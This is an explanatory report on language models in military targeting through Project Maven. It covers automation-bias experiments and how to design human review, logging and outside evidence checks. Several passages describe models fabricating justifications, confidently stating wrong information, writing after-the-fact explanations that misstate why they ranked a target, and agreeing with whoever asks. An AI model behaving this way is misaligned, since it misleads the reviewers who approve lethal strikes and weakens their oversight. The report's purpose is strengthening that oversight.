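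The figures closely match another claim in Manson's book. In a passage that CSIS quotes, an anonymous official at the geospatial agency said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS also says that 1,000 strikes in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven. Together, these multiples imply about 100 a day before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 with language models added. The figures and the official's claim both reached the public through Manson and may come from the same official, so they should not count as two separate confirmations.

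Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds. If each target needed the two-hour check from the earlier illustration of a fixed site, a command would need 1,250 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The output figure is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know how many people can check the targets.

*Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar claim about planning from Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. With 40-hour weeks, that would be a drop from four hours of work per strike to about 14 seconds. Sankar is describing his own company's product, and he denies that AI picks the targets. But if his figures are right, nobody could read the evidence for a strike in the time spent planning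 it, so unless someone checked the evidence before planning began, it went unchecked.

Computers began replacing people in military decision-making before language models were used for it. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson describes a decision process that involved a human at six points. Maven's developers were replacing the human with a computer at three of them and reducing the human to a supervisor at one. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, and Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership only in November 2024. She argues that the public would need to know how long the military spends on each decision, and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target, to judge the effect of the added speed.

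### Which models Maven uses now

Maven has probably stopped using Claude, but no public source identifies the model that replaced it. The Pentagon ordered contractors to remove Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use. In October 2026 Sankar told CBS that the replacement had happened and had not affected operations. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which users can run on their own computers.

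Sankar was describing the department as a whole. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, applies his remarks to Maven, which is reasonable since the interviewer had asked what was replacing Claude. But his list does not show which model drafts target files, or whether every command uses the same one. He also said that people who build AI applications choose their own models, so two officers on the same platform could get different answers to the same question.

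Replacing the model can change the results even if the screen looks the same. In March, Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that many of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Claude. One of them expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Instructions that made one model keep its caveats may not have the same effect on another. In the product-matching test described earlier, changing only the instructions made a model miss more matches.

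Sankar's assurance that operations did not suffer is not a measurement of accuracy. A unit should keep a few hundred questions with known answers and test each new model on them before staff rely on it. If each draft names the model and version that produced it, as any algorithm's finding should, the unit can tell which files to recheck when someone finds a fault.

### Measuring unsupported claims and omissions

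There appears to be no public figure for how often Maven's language models make unsupported claims, leave out caveats or cite the wrong report. CSET warns commanders that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications, but it gives no rate. Error rates measured on ordinary news articles or company documents would be only a rough guide, since intelligence reports are full of aliases, hedged wording and sources that repeat one another.

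A unit can measure the rates on its own reports, provided that it counts three kinds of error separately.

| Error | What testers count | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | Statements that none of the retrieved reports supports | All the retrieved reports |
| Wrong citation | Citations to a report that does not support the statement | The cited report |
| Omission | Important facts missing from the answer | A list that analysts write beforehand from their own search |

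The list used to check for omissions takes the most work, but without it the warehouse draft would pass the test. Testers who read only the reports the model cited would not learn about the charity's lorries.

A supplier can advertise the share of a model's sentences that have support, but a commander who approves whole target files needs to know what share of files contain an unsupported sentence. If 97 per cent of sentences have support and the errors are independent, about 26 per cent of ten-sentence files will contain at least one unsupported sentence.

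Small tests can also make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model includes all 50 important caveats in a test, its true omission rate could still be about 6 per cent. The test should include long files, old reports and reports that contradict each other, because a model may do well on short, consistent files and fail on these.

### Explanations written after the answer

When an officer doubts a recommendation and asks the model to justify it, the reply is usually clear and well organised, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached the recommendation. The model writes the reply in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe what actually produced the ranking. For example, a site may have come first because its report was at the top of the search results, while the explanation gives its military importance as the reason.

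Such a reply can add little evidence, as the match rule from the section on joining records shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer considers a target 70 per cent likely to be what its file describes. If the model can write a convincing justification for 95 per cent of correct targets and 90 per cent of wrong ones, reading one raises the probability only to 71 per cent. If analysts instead obtain a new image showing launchers, which they would expect to find at 80 per cent of correct targets and 5 per cent of wrong ones, the probability rises to 97 per cent.

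A tester can measure this by giving the model targets known to be wrong and asking it to justify attacking them. If reviewers cannot distinguish those justifications from the ones for real targets, the model's justifications should not count toward approving a target.

Asking the model to check its own answer helps somewhat more. The check may reveal that two dates conflict, or that the summary overstates the report's certainty. But it cannot find a report that the search missed unless the model searches again, and Manson notes that these models' answers tend to agree with the person asking. "List every use of this building that the reports describe" is therefore a better instruction than "Confirm that this is a rocket store."

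Records made while the system was working are better evidence than later explanations. Some people told Manson that Maven could improve accountability because the platform tags every piece of data and lets investigators trace it. Doing the same for a language model requires a log of the question, the instructions, the searches, the reports returned, the original draft and every human edit. If the log keeps only the final text, an investigator may have to ask the model for reasons, possibly after the unit has replaced that model.

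### Opening the sources and asking again

The reviewer should first open the report behind each statement that makes the site a target. In the warehouse example, those are the statements about rockets. The report must support the statement at the same level of certainty, so "possibly rockets" does not support "rocket storage". If the citation leads to another summary, as with report C, the reviewer has to find and read the original report.

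While the reports are open, the reviewer can compare three dates: when someone observed the activity, when someone wrote the report, and when the model drafted the file. Only the first shows how old the evidence is. Someone observed the activity at the warehouse on 3 March, but the file shows 2 May.

To find contrary evidence, the reviewer should run a new search for all reports on the location, with no filter for weapons and over a longer period, and then for any that describe civilian use. This would find report B, which mentions the charity's lorries. The reviewer should open these reports too, since a model asked for objections may invent one.

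Asking the question again in different words tests how much the answer depended on the phrasing. For example, "What is this warehouse used for?" may retrieve reports that "Which buildings store rockets?" did not. If the answers differ, the reviewer should compare the lists of retrieved reports and search by hand for whatever explains the difference. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same model probably processed the same records both times.

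Reviewers have time to make these checks on planned targets. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each of three reports per target, 1,000 targets take 100 hours, or about one day's work for 13 analysts. The extra searches might double that. A command that can plan 1,000 strikes in four hours has saved far more time than the checks take, and can use some of it to read the reports.

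## What human reviewers catch and miss

A reviewer who has time to open the reports behind a target can still approve a bad record or reject a good one. Researchers first studied the mistakes people make with automated advice in aviation, and later in hospitals. They have studied military decisions much less, and most of the military experiments described here used students or members of the public. Medical results help fill the gap, because a radiologist checking a suggested diagnosis and an analyst checking a suggested target both judge evidence that already has a label.

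### Three ways for a review to fail

An error of commission happens when someone follows wrong advice. In the warehouse example, an officer would make one by approving the draft file for a "rocket storage" site when the informant had said only "possibly rockets".

An error of omission happens when someone misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Central Command staff may have made this error before the Minab strike if they relied on Maven to flag old information.

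Automation bias covers both errors. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which a person rejects an automated recommendation they should have accepted. An analyst who saw the software label a tractor as a tank last week may dismiss its correct identification of a tank today. Aversion can also kill civilians if the analyst dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school.

The three mistakes differ in how much evidence they leave for an inspector. After an error of commission, the evidence against the recommendation is usually in the file or in a report it cites, and the log may show whether the reviewer opened that report. An error of omission leaves almost no evidence, so the inspector has to work out what the reviewer should have searched for and check whether anyone did. An inspector can detect algorithm aversion only if the unit keeps rejected recommendations and later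 learns which were right.

A unit that approves 99 per cent of recommendations may have excellent software or inattentive reviewers. An inspector cannot tell which from the approval rate alone, and would also need to know how many of the recommendations were wrong.

### Why a system that is usually right is hard to check

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the literature in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found automation bias in people with only one task, typically a diagnosis that took a lot of work to verify. Researchers had previously expected it mainly in people who monitor a machine while doing several other things. Some checks in targeting are much harder than others. An analyst can look at a picture to check whether the machine has labelled a truck correctly, but may need days to establish whether two phone records belong to the same man.

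Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, report that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Checking a system less is partly reasonable when it is nearly always right, but a reviewer who stops checking will miss the rare case that is wrong.

An experiment on radiologists shows how much wrong suggestions can reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers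 fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

Experience helped a good deal, but wrong advice still misled experts on cases they would usually have got right. The experiment cannot show how much of the fall was due to the first ten cases, because every reader saw them.

When wrong recommendations are rare, a careful reviewer can also look unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2 per cent of the correct ones. The reviewer rejects about 30 recommendations, of which about 20 were correct. Two out of three rejections are therefore mistakes, even though the review has halved the number of wrong recommendations that get through. A commander who sees only the delays may press the reviewer to approve more.

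Anchoring is the tendency of a first answer to influence later judgement. An analyst who reads "IRGC facility" before looking at the image already has an answer and needs a reason to abandon it. CSET also warns commanders about confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and recency bias, the habit of giving too much weight to the latest information. It expects stress to make such biases more of a problem.

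The evidence on workload and fatigue is less consistent. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) states that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the machine has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. Lyell and Coiera link automation bias to mental workload, but they describe the research as fragmented and note that few studies tested the effect against a control group.

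However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns about unsafe prescriptions, found that people missed errors the software had not flagged and acted on false alerts, and that neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made any difference to this. They made far fewer prescribing errors when the alerts were correct, which is why hospitals keep such software. A unit should not assume that reviewers are reliable because they are rested and working in quiet conditions.

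The fluent prose of language models may add to the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors followed a language model's wrong advice on diagnoses. The studies in *Augmentation or erosion?* did not directly test whether doctors would have resisted the same advice given only as a score.

### Nine thousand adults identify aircraft

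Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a military version of such an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

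After five practice rounds with feedback, participants played ten test rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds, depending on the difficulty. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could change their answer. The instructions described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

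Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they changed depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's familiarity, experience and knowledge, and estimated that people with the lowest scores would switch 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent, and those with the highest scores 16 per cent. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

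If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course like the eight-hour one the Army plans for Maven could turn sceptical beginners into overconfident ones. But the experiment compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone through a course, so a unit would need to test whether this happens.

Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, and people who do little better than guessing have good reason to listen to a supposedly trained adviser. The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

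People changed their answers somewhat more often in the harder rounds, which had a shorter time limit and hid more of the aircraft. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

### The West Point comparison

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by comparing the picture with a guide.

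The paper also uses a regression model to estimate the rate of following wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, about twice the first pair of figures. The two calculations divide by different numbers of trials.

The first pair of rates divides by 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians. Those totals are close to the expected number of all easier rounds with an AI adviser, including rounds with correct advice, where nobody could have followed wrong advice. The regression used only rounds with wrong advice. If these were half of the total, as random assignment would produce on average, dividing by that half gives simple rates very close to the regression's.

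| Following wrong AI advice, as a share of | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Rounds with wrong advice (estimated as half) | 20 of about 258 (8%) | 143 of about 796 (18%) |
| Rounds with wrong advice and a right first answer (rough estimate) | 20 of about 199 (10%) | 143 of about 414 (35%) |

The last row is the most useful to a commander because it estimates how often wrong advice led someone to abandon a right answer. The estimate assumes that people's first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. The practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft, so first answers in the test were probably less accurate and the true rates somewhat higher. Cadets did clearly better than civilians on all three measures.

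The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. Cadets would have received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these, or 89 per cent, as algorithm aversion. In most of those 229 rounds, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and kept it. They count any failure to switch as a rejection, and they acknowledge that this can't distinguish distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's own answer. The near-identical rates for cadets and civilians therefore do not establish that the two groups are equally averse to good advice, or support the paper's conclusion that both were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad.

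Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the instructions called the adviser extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they called it still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Relying more on a better-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. A supplier's unsupported claim of extensive testing might therefore sway the same cadets just as much.

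Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, may explain the cadets' advantage. The regression gives little support to the idea that teaching about AI helped, because people who knew more about AI were not detectably better at resisting wrong advice. West Point may also admit people who are already careful or good at the task. The groups' results could also differ because the civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and because fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

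The test also differs from work in a targeting centre. Cadets are not yet officers, and identifying one aircraft from a picture is much simpler than judging a file based on 30 reports. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. It therefore cannot show whether cadets would have noticed an outdated record that no alert had flagged.

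### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a less reassuring result. The researchers simulated armed drone missions. To make participants take the task seriously, they showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike leaves behind. In each round, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

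The robot's assessments were random. It warned participants that it could be wrong, but they did not know that it was no more accurate than chance, and they were not told during the task whether they had been right.

| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

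The online group ended up less accurate than the 50 per cent they could have got by guessing. This can happen because random advice is usually wrong when it differs from a competent person's answer. If someone is right 65 per cent of the time, a robot giving random advice is right in only about 35 per cent of the cases where the two differ. A person who switches to the robot's answer each time will do worse than one who ignores it.

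People who kept their answer after the robot agreed with them also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement contained no information. An approving officer may therefore record high confidence in a target because the software agreed. The robot's appearance mattered much less. Participants reversed their answers 65.1 per cent of the time even when it was a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box.

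Participants were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill. That gives some protection against wrong advice to attack, but participants were still willing to reverse their decisions on whether to fire in about two-thirds of disagreements.

These reversal rates are far above the rough estimates of 10 and 35 per cent for the aircraft test. A likely reason is that people trying to remember a symbol could no longer see it, while those identifying an aircraft could compare its features with a guide. The participants also differed, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task bears no resemblance to how militaries identify targets, so the size of the effect should not be applied to a targeting centre. The comparison is still a reason to ask whether reviewers there can see the original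 evidence or only a label and a recommendation.

Advice can also change judgements that have no agreed right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with a robot or human assistant for three months in simulated command exercises. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant more civilian deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When the assistant recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again.

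The robot and the human assistant were about equally persuasive. No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The study also does not measure whether cadets catch errors. It is relevant to decisions such as how many civilian deaths to accept, where a recommendation on the screen may shift an officer's judgement and a later one may shift it back.

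Research on serving military personnel has mostly been about their opinions. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 experiment in the US military, as showing that some military respondents trust AI in principle but are conservative about how it should be used and overseen. Officers' stated trust in AI is useful for planning training, but it does not predict how many false merges they would find in a target file.

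### Whether a person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, a human and an AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was small, at 0.23 of a standard deviation. Adding AI helped when the human was the better of the two, but when the AI was better, adding a human made performance worse.

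*AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to update that analysis as new studies appear, and gives a larger loss of 0.35. The margins of error overlap widely (0.07 to 0.39 in the original and 0.18 to 0.52 in the update), so the increase is not good evidence that human-AI teams have become worse.

A reviewer who catches many errors can still make the results less accurate overall. Let *a* be the share of the software's yes-or-no answers that are right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer reverses, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer reverses. Review improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*) × *c* exceeds *a* × *s*. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. A reviewer who reverses 30 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones lowers accuracy from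 90 to 84 per cent.

This is a poor argument for removing the reviewer from targeting because it assumes both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In the same example, the reviewer stops three of every ten wrong answers. If those wrong answers are civilians marked for attack, a commander should accept many mistaken rejections to stop them, because a unit can usually look again at a rejected target but cannot undo a strike.

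Comparing a human-machine team with the better of the two working alone assumes that someone knows which is better, and a unit in a new theatre may not. The team's record is more favourable when compared with people working unaided. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research mainly on health care and reported that most studies found better overall performance with decision-support software, but that users often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. A commander using such software can therefore see fewer mistakes in total, but also some that no unaided analyst would have made.

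### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two military disasters show that telling crews to trust the machine less, or more, is not enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in the system's automatic tracking and in its equipment for recognising friendly aircraft. They also blame the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

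A crew that fires on a friendly aircraft because the system misidentified it has made an error of commission, but that label can put too much blame on the crew. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures tell operators to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who set those procedures. An investigator should read the orders and training materials before concluding that an operator was biased.

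The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

That description slightly oversimplifies the case, which is better evidence that expectation and stress can make people misread or overlook accurate data than that people generally dislike algorithms. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards them. The system held the correct information, but the captain seems not to have received a single clear recommendation to hold fire. The crew may have misread or overlooked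 the data because they already expected an attack, rather than because they distrusted the system.

In both cases the crews had very little time and believed that waiting could get people killed. People reviewing a planned strike on a building are seldom in that position.

### Better training or an impossible task

Some researchers conclude that training can teach reviewers how far to trust a system. The West Point results support this most directly, and the experienced radiologists' smaller losses are consistent with it. CSET recommends that people who use decision-support systems in lethal operations pass an examination for the role. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that experienced soldiers with good judgement can use software responsibly even if they cannot see how it works.

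None of these experiments trained one group of reviewers, left another untrained, and compared how many errors each found in realistic target files. Without such a test, nobody can say how much training would help or how long the benefit would last once the software had been right for several months.

Others think the work itself keeps even well-trained reviewers from catching errors. Wood and Rebera concede part of this, writing that a person formally in control may not understand the system, or may be unable to monitor or intervene in every step. Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. The reported reviews of Lavender's suggestions, some only 20 seconds long, gave officers little chance to use any training they had.

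But the evidence for this view comes from tasks that differ from targeting in ways that could exaggerate the problem. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had no sources to consult, and nobody else checked their work. In a targeting centre, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander may have days to examine a planned target, and each can send the file back. If all three rely on the same summary, however, they may repeat the same mistake instead of catching it.

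Much of the disagreement over human review depends on what the reviewer can see. In Wood and Rebera's example, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a person reviews the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. Training helps here because the video shows that the man is unarmed. It might not have helped in the Takhar strike, because the proof that the analysts had the wrong man was not in the phone data they were studying.

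## Setting up a review that finds errors, and measuring it

To find the mistaken identity in Takhar and act on it, a reviewer would have needed evidence from outside the phone data, time to read it and the authority to stop the strike. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to an automated decision does not by itself improve the outcome. A unit has to decide what the reviewer sees first, which evidence comes from outside the system, how much time each case gets, who may stop it, and what gets logged.

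### What the reviewer sees first

The unit can hide the stored label until the reviewer has written a description of the site, so that the label does not anchor the reviewer's judgment. Experiments suggest that this kind of delay helps.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways to delay an AI's suggestion, using 199 American adults. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table gives the results for meals the AI got wrong.

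| | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Answer first, wait or ask | 27% | 48% |

Wrong advice shown at once lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and delaying the advice reduced that loss by 19 points. Across all the meals, including those on which the AI was right, people were equally accurate with immediate and delayed advice. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

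People who answer first can still move towards the software's answer once they see it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' unaided assessments with the ones they gave after seeing an AI's advice. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, whether or not that made them more accurate, and they moved further under time pressure. The system should save the first judgement and prevent edits to it, so that an inspector can see what the reviewer thought before the advice appeared.

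In the study by Kahn and colleagues, the West Point cadets also answered before seeing any advice. They might have followed wrong advice more often if the screen had shown the label from the start, as a target file usually does.

### Reasons, confidence figures and explanations

Some designers want reviewers to write down why the software might be wrong. The idea may be sound, but a study cited as evidence for it does not appear to support it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) credits that study with showing that the practice reduces reliance on bad advice. The study appears to be the one by Buçinca and colleagues, because the paper cites the same reference when it quotes their definition. None of the designs they report asked anyone for a reason.

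Reviewers can also become less willing to reject an output if rejecting it takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68 per cent, against 66 for the first group). In targeting, wrong approvals matter more than wrong rejections, because approving a bad file can kill people. If an officer has to write a paragraph to reject a target but needs only one click to approve it, the unit should ask for a paragraph in both cases.

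In the meal experiment, showing people a message with the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain made no detectable difference compared with showing only the explanation. A confidence figure also cannot reveal an error that left no trace in the data, such as an outdated record that no newer record contradicts.

Explanations have a poor record as a defence against wrong advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone and 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised this to 88.5 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites research on psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect users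 from deliberately bad recommendations.

One possible reason is that people hardly read the explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimating the age of a pregnancy from scans took 17.2 seconds per image without an explanation and 19.6 seconds with one, a difference that was not significant.

Explanations can even make review worse. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and relied on the AI more. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* also cites studies suggesting that explanations may make people worse at detecting mistakes. The test described earlier, with justifications for targets known to be wrong, would show whether a unit's own reviewers have this problem.

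### Evidence from outside the system

Reviewers cannot detect some errors from the screen alone, however carefully they look. The planners of the Minab strike, for instance, never saw the 2019 note. Suppose that 30 per cent of errors are like this, and that each reviewer independently catches 60 per cent of the rest.

| Reviewers | Calculation | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 + 70 × 0.4 | 58% |
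| Two | 30 + 70 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 41% |
| Three | 30 + 70 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 34% |
| Any number | 30 + a shrinking remainder | Never less than 30% |

Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they tend to miss the same things. In the emissions test, people caught 82 per cent of errors such as a wrong digit, but only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the reporting rules. A second checker with the same training would mostly catch the same simple errors. Laboratory studies have had mixed results on whether a second person helps to find rare targets, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

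Suppose a single reviewer also has an outside source that exposes half of the hidden errors. Then 43 per cent of all errors remain, about as many as if the unit had added a second reviewer instead. With two reviewers and the outside source, 26 per cent remain, which is fewer than any number of reviewers could reach from the screen alone. These figures depend entirely on the invented rates. The experiments on remedies help little in estimating the real rates, because they mostly changed the screen or the order of steps and left the evidence the same.

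The reviewer can judge whether a source is independent by asking what single mistake would make both the source and the target record wrong. For example, a new image does not depend on what an informant said, and a conversation with someone who knows the man does not depend on who had the phone. A second language model reading the same reports may catch a bad summary, but it adds no evidence about the building.

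### Fourteen minutes a case

Suppose a centre receives 1,000 nominations in a day and has 20 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift. That gives them 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes per nomination. If two people must check every case, each has 7.2 minutes. These figures leave out time for meals, handovers and discussion. If reviewers spent the two hours per site suggested earlier for a proper check of a fixed target, the same staff could check only 120 sites.

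A twelve-hour shift may also be too long for this work. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, but that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which the detection rate of screeners with a heavy workload began to fall after ten minutes. Reading a file is more varied than watching bags, so the limit may not apply. But if reviewers could spend only half the shift at the screen, the average time per review would fall to 7.2 minutes with one reviewer per case and 3.6 with two.

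Giving every case the same time is wasteful. If 900 of the nominations got five minutes each, the other 100 could get 99 minutes each. The longer check should include cases with old images, a single source, conflicting records or civilians nearby. The software's score is a poor way to choose them, since a wrong record can have a high score. The unit should also give the longer check to a random sample of the 900, because otherwise it won't learn what the short check misses.

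If reviewers still have too little time, the remaining remedy is to accept fewer nominations. That decision belongs to the commander who sets the pace, not to the reviewer. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, include speed among the pressures that can distort human oversight of targeting.

### Who may stop a case

The unit has to decide beforehand what happens when a reviewer and the software disagree. Under one rule, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks any tie. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested this rule by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. It produced the right answer about 4.5 percentage points more often than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide.

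The tie-break would be a poor rule for approving targets. When the AI was wrong, the tie-break did about 12 points worse than people who received the AI's advice. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47 per cent of disagreements, because people working separately often made the same mistake as the AI. People who saw the advice kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time. The tie-break did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases and every mistake counted equally.

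In targeting, a disagreement should stop the case. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong and that each reviewer independently judges 80 per cent of cases correctly. The first reviewer approves 20 of the wrong nominations and rejects the other 80. Under the tie-break, the second reviewer then approves 16 of those 80, so 36 wrong nominations go through. If the first reviewer's objection is enough to stop a case, only 20 go through.

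However, the first reviewer also stops 180 sound nominations, so 260 cases need more work. At an hour each, they would take more than the 240 hours that the 20 reviewers have in a day. A commander should know this before adopting the rule, because a unit that lacks time to investigate its stopped cases will be tempted to release them without investigation.

Any reviewer, however junior, should be able to stop a case without asking permission. Only a named officer should be able to release it, and that officer should have to record what new evidence resolved the doubt, rather than just writing "Reviewed, no change."

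### What the log should record

The log should record the reviewer's first judgement, when the software's label appeared, the final judgement and the reason for any change. It should also record which reports and images the reviewer opened, who stopped or released the case, and on what evidence. An inspector can then compare first and final judgements across many cases. If nearly all the changes move towards the software's answer, even in cases where the software later proved wrong, the reviewers are probably following it.

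Approval rates alone don't measure whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 files, 40 of them wrong, and each approves 970. One may have rejected 30 of the wrong files, while the other rejected 30 sound files and approved all 40 wrong ones.

Time per case is not a much better measure. In the emissions test, people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. Total time on the task was not correlated with accuracy either, although more time was associated with fewer missed errors after adjusting for age, attitudes and other factors. Time is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be thorough. Nobody can read three reports in 20 seconds, but a reviewer who took 20 minutes may have spent them rereading the same summary.

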